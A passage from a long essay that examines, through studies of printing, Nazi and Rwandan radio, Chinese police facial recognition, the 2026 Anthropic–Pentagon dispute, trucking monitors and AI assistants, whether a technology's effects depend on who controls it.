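The largest gains in literacy came later still, so someone who lived through the siege of Leiden in 1573–74, when the city lost a third of its people, experienced the conflict without most of the benefits of print. Such harm fits badly with a simple version of the control thesis, since many people owned presses and most readers were free to ignore what they printed. Supporters can reply that princes and armies did the killing, and that people were fighting over whether rulers could decide their subjects' religion. That is fair, but although having many owners prevented anyone from monopolising the press, print still helped cause harm through a struggle for control that no printer could win or stop.

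### Bans, licences and the Ottoman delay

Opponents of printing in western Europe achieved little. According to *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010), the scribes' guild of Paris kept presses out for only 20 years, and the Catholic Church restricted works it considered heretical but did not ban printing itself. Rubin doubts that the Church could have stopped printing, since many universities were outside its control.

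The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that succeeded in holding back printing. Its rulers did not approve a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727, although they had been quick to adopt guns. Coşgel and his co-authors explain the difference by the sultan's income, which is total output multiplied by the share he can collect. Suppose printing would double output from 100 to 200, but would weaken the religious scholars who persuade people to obey and pay. If the sultan's share fell from 20% to 8%, his income would drop from 20 to 16, so he would be better off without the presses. Guns raised his income and strengthened the soldiers who supported him. A ruler can also allow only the uses of a technology that don't threaten him.

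The 1727 permission to print looks like that middle course. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) describes a ruling by the empire's chief religious authority that excluded books on Islamic law and theology and appointed scholars to check the rest for mistakes. But Başaran also shows that religious scholars did much of the work of Ottoman printing. After the first printer, İbrahim Müteferrika, died in 1747, the people who revived the press were mainly high-ranking scholars, so they are unlikely to have been firmly opposed to it.

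Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing before 1727. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) finds that the surviving documents don't support the story that two sultans outlawed it. She treats the story as a rumour that began among European writers, spread to Ottomans in the nineteenth century, and became standard among historians in the twentieth. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists other explanations for the delay in printing, including a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic letters. Istanbul also had Jewish printers, so the authorities did not object to every press. The Turkish press stood idle for long periods even with official permission, which suggests that demand was weak. The Ottoman delay is therefore poor evidence that a ruler kept books from people who wanted them.

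### German radio before and after Hitler

Radio was easier to control than printing, because a few transmitters could serve a whole country. German stations began broadcasting in 1923, and from 1926 a regulation kept politics off the air. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. The democratic Weimar government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches that favoured its own side. Most other parties got some airtime, but the Nazis and Communists got almost none.

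Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the radio stations. He had never been allowed on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. The figures in the table come from *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015).

| Election | Slant of political broadcasts | Radio appearances by Nazis in the campaign | Nazi share of the vote |
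|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | no campaign broadcasts | 0 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | pro-government | 0 | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | mostly pro-government | 3 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | pro-government | 0 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | pro-Nazi | 28 | 43.9% |

The Nazi vote rose enormously while radio was against the party, so the national totals show little about what radio did. Adena and her colleagues instead compared more than 900 districts. They knew where each transmitter stood and how powerful it was, and used an engineering model to calculate how strong its signal would be in every district. From this they predicted the share of households that would pay for a radio subscription. They then asked whether the Nazi vote changed more or less between elections where that share was higher:

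change in Nazi vote share = a + θ × predicted subscription rate + other local factors.

Here a is a constant, and θ is the change in the Nazi vote, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of households with a subscription. Between 1928 and 1930, when broadcasts became political and took the government's side, θ was −0.217. Between November 1932 and March 1933, when the Nazis took over, it was +0.128. The average predicted subscription rate was 18.76% in 1930 and 22.83% in 1933, so the total effects of radio were about

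−0.217 × 18.76 ≈ −4.1 points in 1930, and

0.128 × 22.83 ≈ +2.9 points in 1933.

Without radio, the Nazis would have won about 22% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18%, and about 41% in March 1933 instead of 44%. Between 1930 and 1932, the party also did worse in districts where the radio signal improved. Where the predicted share of households with a radio subscription rose by 8.2 percentage points, the Nazi vote was about 1.9 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

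### Why these estimates are probably causal

Engineers put transmitters in or near big cities to reach as many listeners as possible, and city people voted differently from farmers. Most of Germany is also too flat for hills to have blocked the signal at random. Adena and her colleagues therefore compared districts within the same region and allowed for population, distance from the nearest large city, religion, occupations, unemployment and how people had voted in 1924. Also allowing for the number of local newspapers, cinemas and Hitler speeches made little difference.

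Places with good reception might still have differed from other places in ways the economists couldn't measure. Those differences should have affected votes before radio became political, but a strong signal did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, when nobody could campaign on air. The economists ran 156 checks of this kind on elections from the 1920s and found about as many significant results as chance alone would produce.

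The change of direction is even better evidence, because a hidden difference between districts could explain it only if that difference hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in the same places in 1933. New transmitters do not explain the change either, because the effect still goes from negative to positive when the economists use the signal from a single year for both elections.

The estimate for 1933 is harder to interpret than the one for 1930. In places with good reception, voters started hearing Nazi speeches just as they stopped hearing the government's warnings against Hitler. Some of the party's gain may have come from the end of those warnings rather than from the speeches. The new government was also arresting Communist leaders and attacking its opponents' meetings. This happened with or without local radio, so it can't easily explain the difference between districts, but it made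 the election much less free than the earlier ones.

### What the change of control shows

Between November 1932 and March 1933, the people choosing Germany's radio programmes changed, but the transmitters, receivers and listeners stayed largely the same. Radio, which had been reducing the Nazis' vote, began to increase it. This is some of the clearest evidence that a technology's effects can depend on who controls it, because most of the other factors usually used to explain such effects, such as the cost of the equipment or the wealth of its users, barely changed in those four months.

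Individuals never controlled German radio, so its history can't show that radio did good when they did. The Weimar government used it to change how people voted and kept its main opponents off the air. Economists have calculated the broadcasts' persuasion rate, which is the share of the audience that changed its behaviour because of them. This is close to Dahl's measure of power, which is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not have done. If four voters listened for every subscription, the rate was about 37% for the republic's broadcasts in 1930 and 10% for the Nazis' in March 1933. On these figures, the republic was the more benign broadcaster but apparently had more power over its listeners than the Nazis did in their first campaign. The comparison is rough, since the Nazis had less time and were mainly trying to reach poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is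 also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it.

The earlier broadcasts were benign because of their purpose and the limits on the government behind them. Supporters of the control thesis can point out that Germans in 1930 could still read hostile newspapers and vote the government out. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had closed the independent papers and outlawed every other party, and they also prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations. Germans had almost no ability left to refuse. This defence is reasonable, but it fits 1930 better than 1932, when governments without a parliamentary majority ruled by presidential decree.

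Adena and her colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can help protect a young democracy. Their results support this for the elections of 1930 and 1932, but government control of radio also helped Hitler. In the second half of 1932, the government put all the regional broadcasting companies under the interior ministry and ordered a daily "Government Hour" for its ministers. When Hitler became chancellor a few months later, he inherited a centralised system that already broadcast for the government of the day.

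Independent stations might have been harder to take over, but Germany had none to compare. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, thinks that broadcasting naturally suits despotic governments but that independent control and free speech rights can offset this. German radio had no such protections under either government, so its history can't show how well they would have worked.

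### Propaganda and existing prejudice

Radio also seems to have added directly to the persecution of Jews, which is clearer evidence of harm than votes are. Adena and her colleagues counted antisemitic letters sent from each city to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and Jews deported from each city before 1942, when deportation was not yet systematic and often began with a neighbour's denunciation. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 22% more letters and 21% more deportations. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised most of them.

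These are averages, and the effect of radio varied widely between cities. The economists identified places with a long history of prejudice by whether they had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348–50, when many people blamed Jews for the plague. In towns that had, the effect of radio was about three times the average. In towns that had a Jewish community at the time but did not attack it, better reception was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

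The second result suggests that the broadcasts changed people's minds. If radio had only shown antisemites that nobody would punish them, it should have had little effect in tolerant towns, but it had the opposite effect there. The economists' explanation is that people who knew the propaganda was false thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it, and some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

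This evidence is weaker than the evidence on votes. It compares different cities at one time, without a change of broadcaster, so unmeasured differences between the cities are a bigger worry. A massacre six centuries earlier is also an odd measure of opinion in the 1930s, although the pattern is similar when the economists use the far-right vote of 1924 instead. If the results are right, the same broadcasts, under the same owner, made some towns more dangerous for Jews and others slightly safer, so control of the transmitter was not enough to determine radio's effect.

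### One station in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized power and organised the murder of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. The most popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made it clear that nobody would be punished for killing them.

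Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimates how many people took part in the genocide because of RTLM. Rwanda's hills make this easier than in Germany, because a ridge could give two similar villages very different reception. He calculated each village's coverage and compared it with the number of residents later charged with violence during the genocide. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised participation by 12% to 13%. Coverage by a station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, so access to radio alone was not enough.

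He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to RTLM, roughly 10% of the total. Many of them lived where reception was poor. The broadcasts brought about 6,000 people into the militias in villages with reception, and another 16,000 through those villages' influence on their neighbours. These figures count people charged with crimes, not deaths, and some perpetrators killed far more people than others.

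The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, gives radio a smaller role. He concludes that RTLM set off a limited number of attacks and helped to coordinate local leaders, who did much of the recruiting face to face. According to Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), which discusses an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, Straus thinks the broadcasts mattered only because there was already violence around them. Comparing villages with good and bad reception can't disprove this. Every village was in a country where the army, the militias and most of the government were already organising the killing, so the comparison can't show what RTLM would have done without them.

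The two accounts overlap. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 90% of the participation to causes other than RTLM, and his finding that violence spread between villages fits Straus's picture of a few local leaders recruiting others. On either account, RTLM made an existing campaign deadlier, somewhat as the cotton gin made existing slavery more profitable.

RTLM also shows why formal ownership can be a poor guide to control. The government owned a different station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme. Hutu extremists with close ties to the president had founded RTLM, and after his assassination in April 1994 it spoke for the people who had taken over the state. Hutu listeners could in principle have turned it off or ignored it, but that would not have helped a Tutsi family whose neighbours kept listening.

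## AI used by governments and employers to watch and direct people

Governments and employers can use AI to watch people individually, judge what each person is doing and respond to them separately. A radio station, by contrast, sends everyone the same message and can't tell who acted on it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), in *The Machinery of Power*, call AI a "general-purpose power technology", meaning one that changes how people exercise power in many settings, as writing, cameras and locks did before it.

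In Dahl's definition, A has power over B when A can get B to do something B otherwise would not do. To use that power, A has to find out what B is doing, decide how to respond, and then respond. If a machine does part of that work more cheaply or more accurately, A can control more people, control more of what each of them does, or fail less often.

### Four ways to shape behaviour

Shevlane and Dafoe describe four main ways in which one person can change what another does. All of them are much older than computers.

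| Method | How it works | Older example | Computerised example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Makes an action difficult or impossible | Gatekeepers questioned travellers before letting them into a medieval city | Amazon deleted copies of *1984* from customers' devices in 2009, after selling them by mistake |
| Incentive | Rewards or punishes an action | Cotton mills fined workers who came late | Uber can suspend drivers who turn down too many trips |
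| Instruction | Tells a person what to do next | Governments cabled orders to diplomats abroad | Uber's app sends a driver to a particular passenger |
| Persuasion | Changes what a person wants or believes | Kings sent out messengers on horseback | Advertisers choose messages to suit a person's browsing |

Each method requires collecting data, processing it and acting on the result. A speed camera does all three. It collects data by bouncing radio waves off a car. A computer then works out the speed, compares it with the limit, reads the number plate and looks up the owner, who gets a fine in the post. The camera would be useless if the local authority had no legal right to fine drivers. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "background power resources" for things like legal authority, money and reputation, which a machine can't supply.

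Better information can also shift control between people without changing their formal relationship. Before the telegraph, an American naval captain in Asia had to make his own decisions. Afterwards, one admiral complained, he became "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". His government had always had the right to give him orders, but the telegraph gave it enough information to make those orders useful.

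Punched cards did something similar for officials at home. Clerks punched each survey answer as a hole in a card, and machines sorted and counted the cards. The U.S. government took seven years to produce tables from its 1880 census, but with the machines it took only two for the more complicated 1890 census. In 1911 the British government asked a new question, about how many children had been born in each household, and used the machines to compare the answers with the fathers' occupations. Officials feared that the working classes were growing too fast, and wanted the figures for future eugenic policies. The government later used the same kind of machine to calculate soldiers' pensions and keep the accounts of the new welfare system, and many people presumably welcomed these uses.

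AI extends this kind of processing to information that older computers could not interpret. Shevlane and Dafoe pick out four capabilities. AI can work with pictures, speech, video and ordinary text, and convert between them. It can identify people by their faces, voices or the way they walk. It can judge behaviour against loose concepts such as politeness, whereas older software could only count or match things. And it can predict how a particular person will respond to different treatment. They think identification gets too much attention compared with the others and has less room to improve.

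Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that giving everybody AI need not spread power more evenly, because a tool is worth more to someone with money, data or legal authority. Suppose a warehouse worker and her employer have the same AI system. She can use it to check her contract or look for another job, while he can use it to compare her pace with everyone else's and also has the power to dismiss her. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to strengthen existing authority in many areas, much as the cotton gin made slaveholders' existing power more profitable.

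Shevlane and Dafoe argue from examples and don't measure whether people with authority have gained more from AI than others have. They also leave open whether the changes would be good, and their definition of power excludes the advantages people have simply because of their place in society.

### What language models have changed

In 2021, a company that wanted software to recognise rudeness usually had to collect many examples and pay people to label them. A manager can now describe rudeness to a language model in a sentence or two and have it assess every recorded call. The same model can summarise an employee's file and draft a warning letter. Processing data now costs so little that an organisation is limited mainly by what data it can get and what it has the authority to do with it.

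Suppose a call-centre supervisor has time to listen to 1% of calls, and takes £50 off an employee's bonus for each rude remark she hears. The expected cost of a rude remark is

0.01 × £50 = £0.50.

If a model checks every call and catches 90% of rude remarks, the expected cost of a rude remark rises to £45. The employer could cut the fine to £1 and still deter more rudeness than before, since the expected cost would be 90p. Cheap monitoring can therefore lead to milder punishments than the heavy fines mill owners used. But if the model also flags 1% of polite calls as rude, an employee who takes 5,000 calls a year would get about 50 fines she did not deserve, and perhaps nobody would have time to hear her appeals.

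Language models have also made it cheaper to persuade people individually. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) cites research in which people who wrote with the help of a politically slanted model shifted their opinions towards the model's slant. It also points out that if people come to use AI assistants for most computer tasks, the assistants' designers will influence what they know. This influence is harder to notice than a Nazi speech on the radio, because each user gets a different response, often one they asked for.

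### Police face recognition in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and political control comes from Chinese police forces. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. It identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition AI companies. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

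Local police bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations over the next quarter. These purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

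Growing cities might have had both more protests and more money for technology. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how easily people can gather and police can respond. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, best predicted unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more AI purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

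It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where police already had more AI. With everything in standard deviations, their simplest estimate is roughly

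unrest = 0.918 × W − 0.227 × W × A + other factors,

where W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is the amount of facial recognition that police had bought by the previous quarter, relative to the average. Where A is zero, an increase of one in W raises unrest by 0.918. Where A is one, it raises unrest by 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, which is about a quarter less. Having more AI and more cameras together reduced the effect of the weather by at least half, but cameras alone did not reduce it.

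AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result is not just due to richer or better-run local governments. But police AI purchases, unlike the weather, were a choice, and forces that bought more may have become stricter in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, and its simplest version is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Censorship could have hidden some events, though Beraja and colleagues found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

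The companies gained too. Within two years of its first police contract following unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers such as shops. Firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that competitors without contracts lost out. Selling technology for controlling protesters therefore helped firms pay for products that other people may have found useful.

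The study shows a gain in control over others, but nobody measured whether residents of prefectures with more facial recognition became less healthy or less satisfied. In many of the events, people demanded things like material aid or a change of policy, so suppressing the events could have left people poorer as well as less free. However, some residents may have felt safer.

### Newer surveillance in China and in democracies

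More recent reports on China describe systems that do much more than match faces. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes AI used in censorship, policing, courts and prisons, and efforts to build language models that can monitor writing in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. These sources show what officials want and what some of them are building, but they can't show how well the systems work.

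Police in democracies use some of the same technology under different rules. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition and made 962 arrests, by its own count. The system gave ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The arrest figures don't show whether crime fell, or how many suspects the police would have found anyway.

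U.S. immigration agents began using the phone app Mobile Fortify in 2025 to identify people from their faces. The news site 404 Media published a government document showing that people can't decline a scan and the government keeps the photographs, even those of citizens, for 15 years. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. It makes exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

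People in a democracy can't always refuse surveillance, but they usually have ways to challenge it. Police searched Okello Chatrie's phone records, but he was able to take his case to the Supreme Court and get a ruling that limits later searches. A Uyghur whose name comes up in a police database has no comparable protection.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) went to court after disagreeing over whether a supplier can limit how its AI is used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations,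 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In late 2025 the department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, police can already buy location data that phone apps collect. A person's movements on one afternoon may reveal little, but an AI system could combine years of such records with what she has written and bought. It could do this for millions of people without anyone breaking the law.

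Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses. The Pentagon also objected to a private company having a veto over the armed forces. This objection is serious by the control thesis's own standard, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

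On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

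Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

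Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

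Both rulings concern how the government treated a supplier, and neither settles how far it may use AI to watch Americans. The restriction was also weaker than the publicity suggested, because Anthropic could not see directly how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the contract. Its competitors OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. A company's refusal to take part in surveillance protects people only if other suppliers also refuse or the law forbids the surveillance.

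### Computers in truck cabs

Employers began monitoring workers by computer long before language models existed, and some of the best evidence of the effects comes from American trucking. In the 1980s, a trucking company knew when a driver arrived but not how he had driven. On a 600-mile trip, he could drive for ten hours at 60 miles an hour, or drive for eight hours at 75 and rest for two. The faster way used more fuel and put more wear on the truck, but the company couldn't tell which he had done.

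Drivers who owned their trucks had a reason to drive carefully, because they paid for the fuel and repairs themselves. But they could also hold out for better terms or spend time looking for other loads, which was a drawback for the company. On-board computers, which recorded speed and engine use, gave companies another way to encourage careful driving. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard predicted in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) that drivers would own fewer trucks as the computers spread.

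Baker and Hubbard tested this with U.S. government surveys of trucks from 1987 and 1992, when the computers were becoming much more common. Driver ownership fell more in the parts of the industry that adopted more of the computers, especially for long trips, where drivers had more opportunity to speed and rest. They also found that company drivers with the computers drove better than those without. The study tracks types of haul, not individual drivers, so it doesn't show that any particular driver had to sell his truck.

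A driver who owns his truck can turn down a load, take a week off or work for someone else. He also has a large loan and must pay for a new engine if the old one fails, so some drivers may have been glad to trade independence for a steady wage. Baker and Hubbard found that monitoring shifted control to companies, but they did not study whether it left drivers worse off.

Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) estimates that advanced on-board computers had raised the use of trucks' capacity by 13% by 1997, mainly because dispatchers knew where each truck was and could find it another load. Customers probably got some of the benefit through lower prices.

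The sociologist Karen Levy spent several years interviewing truckers and visiting truck stops, trade shows and trucking firms for *Data Driven* (2022). Federal rules limit most drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, after which they must take ten hours off. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, and many falsified the records. Since December 2017, the government has required most long-distance trucks to carry a device that records driving time automatically.

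Levy argues that the devices did not address the main reason drivers broke the rules. Companies usually pay by the mile, so a driver who waits four hours at a warehouse earns little or nothing for the wait and has to make up the lost pay on the road. The electronic clock keeps running while he waits. He also loses some discretion, since he may have to keep driving when he is tired to finish before his hours run out, or stop when he is wide awake. Firms often combined the device with their own software, so a dispatcher could see that a truck had stopped and press the driver to get moving.

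The government introduced the devices to prevent accidents. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, 2021) tested whether they did by comparing large carriers, many of which already had electronic logs, with smaller firms that the rule forced to change. Drivers at the smaller firms broke the limits on hours much less often, but their accidents did not fall, and inspectors caught them speeding and driving unsafely more often. The government had gained more control over drivers' hours without making the roads measurably safer.

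### Algorithmic management

Many employers outside trucking now use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found at least one such tool in 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These tools range from software that draws up shift timetables to AI that assesses the tone of a conversation, so a firm counted in the survey as using one may not watch its staff closely.

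Most managers who used the tools thought the software improved decisions. But more than a quarter worried that nobody was clearly accountable for a bad decision, and similar shares said they could not easily follow the software's reasoning or that it did not adequately protect workers' health. The OECD surveyed managers rather than the people they managed, and managers have some reason to approve of tools that make their own jobs easier. That makes the number who admitted to problems more striking.

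These answers also suggest that control can shift away from a supervisor as well as from her staff. If she can't explain why the software gave a worker a low score, she can't easily overrule it, and the worker has nobody to argue with.

### What monitoring can achieve

Good evidence supports some claims for monitoring. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019) and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no clear effect on violent crime. Most of the cameras did not use AI. Car owners who were spared a theft benefited from surveillance they had no control over.

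Accidents can also fall when employers use recordings to help drivers improve. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski studied two trucking firms that installed cameras triggered by events such as hard braking and had managers discuss the recordings with drivers. The rate of dangerous events fell by 37% at one firm and 52% at the other. The study had no comparison group, so some of the fall could have had other causes. But the result differs from that of the electronic logs, perhaps because the cameras recorded dangerous driving and the logs recorded only hours.

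In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied software that looked for signs of theft by waiters in 392 American restaurants. Theft fell by about 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the thefts could account for. Waiters seem to have put more effort into selling food and drink once stealing became riskier. Honest waiters presumably had little to fear from this software, although some could have lost their jobs because of mistaken accusations.

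Fairness is harder to measure, because people can believe that a system is fair when it isn't. In an experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues had some workers collect their task lists from a machine and others from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Workers still considered the machine much fairer, and those who used it worked about 16% to 18% faster. This helps employers who want workers to trust their software, but it makes workers' trust weak evidence that they are treated fairly.

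Monitoring often fails to deliver even what employers want. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, combined results from 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance on average, and monitoring was associated with slightly more stress and lower job satisfaction. Effects differ between systems, and the restaurant software may have worked because it targeted one kind of misconduct.

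### When people accept monitoring

Workers in Ravid's review viewed monitoring more favourably when employers were open about it and when it was less invasive. The purpose of monitoring matters too. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of American adults opposed using AI to track workers' movements while they worked. Many of the same people probably accept a camera in a car park, which protects them and is not used to decide whether they keep their jobs.

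People can also accept a system because they know little about it. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao tested this with Chinese students in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022). Social credit systems reward or punish people and companies based on conduct such as paying debts and obeying regulations. Support fell significantly among students who learned that the government could also use the systems for political repression. High approval in Chinese opinion polls is therefore poor evidence of informed consent, even if everyone answers honestly.

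People's choices are better evidence of what they want than their answers to a poll. The British mill workers whom Clark studied earned a premium for accepting factory discipline. If workers today can easily leave, jobs with intrusive monitoring should also pay more than similar jobs without it. If the monitored jobs pay the same or less, the workers may like the monitoring, or they may have no better job to go to.

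Truckers had few ways to refuse electronic logs once the government required them. Changing employers did not help, just as it had not helped Manchester mill workers who disliked fixed hours. The rule exempted trucks with engines made before 2000, and some drivers kept or bought old trucks to avoid being monitored. Doing so was expensive, which suggests that those drivers felt strongly about it.

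China has given people some right to refuse facial recognition by private companies. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, a business generally can't make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work. A resident who objects can therefore ask to enter her apartment building with a card. The rules still allow facial recognition in public places for public security, so she can't refuse to be scanned by police cameras on the street.

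## AI assistants and agents that act for individuals

People can also use AI to stand up to the governments and employers that watch them, and the hopeful case for AI depends on uses like these. The economist Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that AI makes knowledge easy to get and spreads it fairly equally, so it should help people dealing with someone better informed, such as patients with doctors, customers with firms, and citizens with politicians. A voter could quickly compare a minister's promise with what he said last year.

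Software that makes expertise cheaper also lets ordinary people monitor people in power. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, a project whose software flags suspicious expense claims by legislators. Anyone can look at the results without having to read thousands of receipts.

But Page sets the condition that AI must serve each person's own interests, and that competition and openness must keep AI companies from slanting the information it gives people.

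### What assistants do for their users

Trials have found uneven benefits. Page cites an experiment in which about 3,000 people investigated political questions. Those who used AI got better at telling true claims from false ones, but only by about as much as those who used an ordinary internet search.

Patients may have more to gain, because doctors know so much more than they do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits over a month at a large public hospital in China, in which randomly chosen patients got free use of a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and their care shifted in the same direction. Patients with the chatbot therefore seem to have gained some influence over their doctors' decisions. But the slant of the advice matched AI developers' worries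 about legal liability, so part of that influence belonged to the companies. The effect on health is unclear. Patients with the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this result was only marginally significant and may reflect when people seek care rather than how well they are.

People can also fail to get useful information from a chatbot that can provide it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and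 newer ones may ask better questions. But a patient who doesn't know which symptom matters may still not mention it.

Who gains least from an AI assistant depends on the task. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved most, while the best workers got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

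In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. Owners who had been doing well did about 15% better, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Unlike a support agent who gets a suggestion for a familiar problem, a business owner has to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

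When two people's agents bargain, one person's gain can be the other's loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long marketplace the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude agents did all the negotiating. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker ones did not notice that they were losing out. The stakes were small, and everyone worked for the same company. But the freedom to switch agents does little for customers who can't tell that their agent is getting them a bad deal.

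### Who decides what an agent may do

An assistant that only gives advice needs nobody else's permission, but an AI agent that buys a ticket or filters a news feed has to work through another company's website or software. That company may not want it there. *Agentic AI* examines four earlier tools that faced similar conflicts of interest: ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters.

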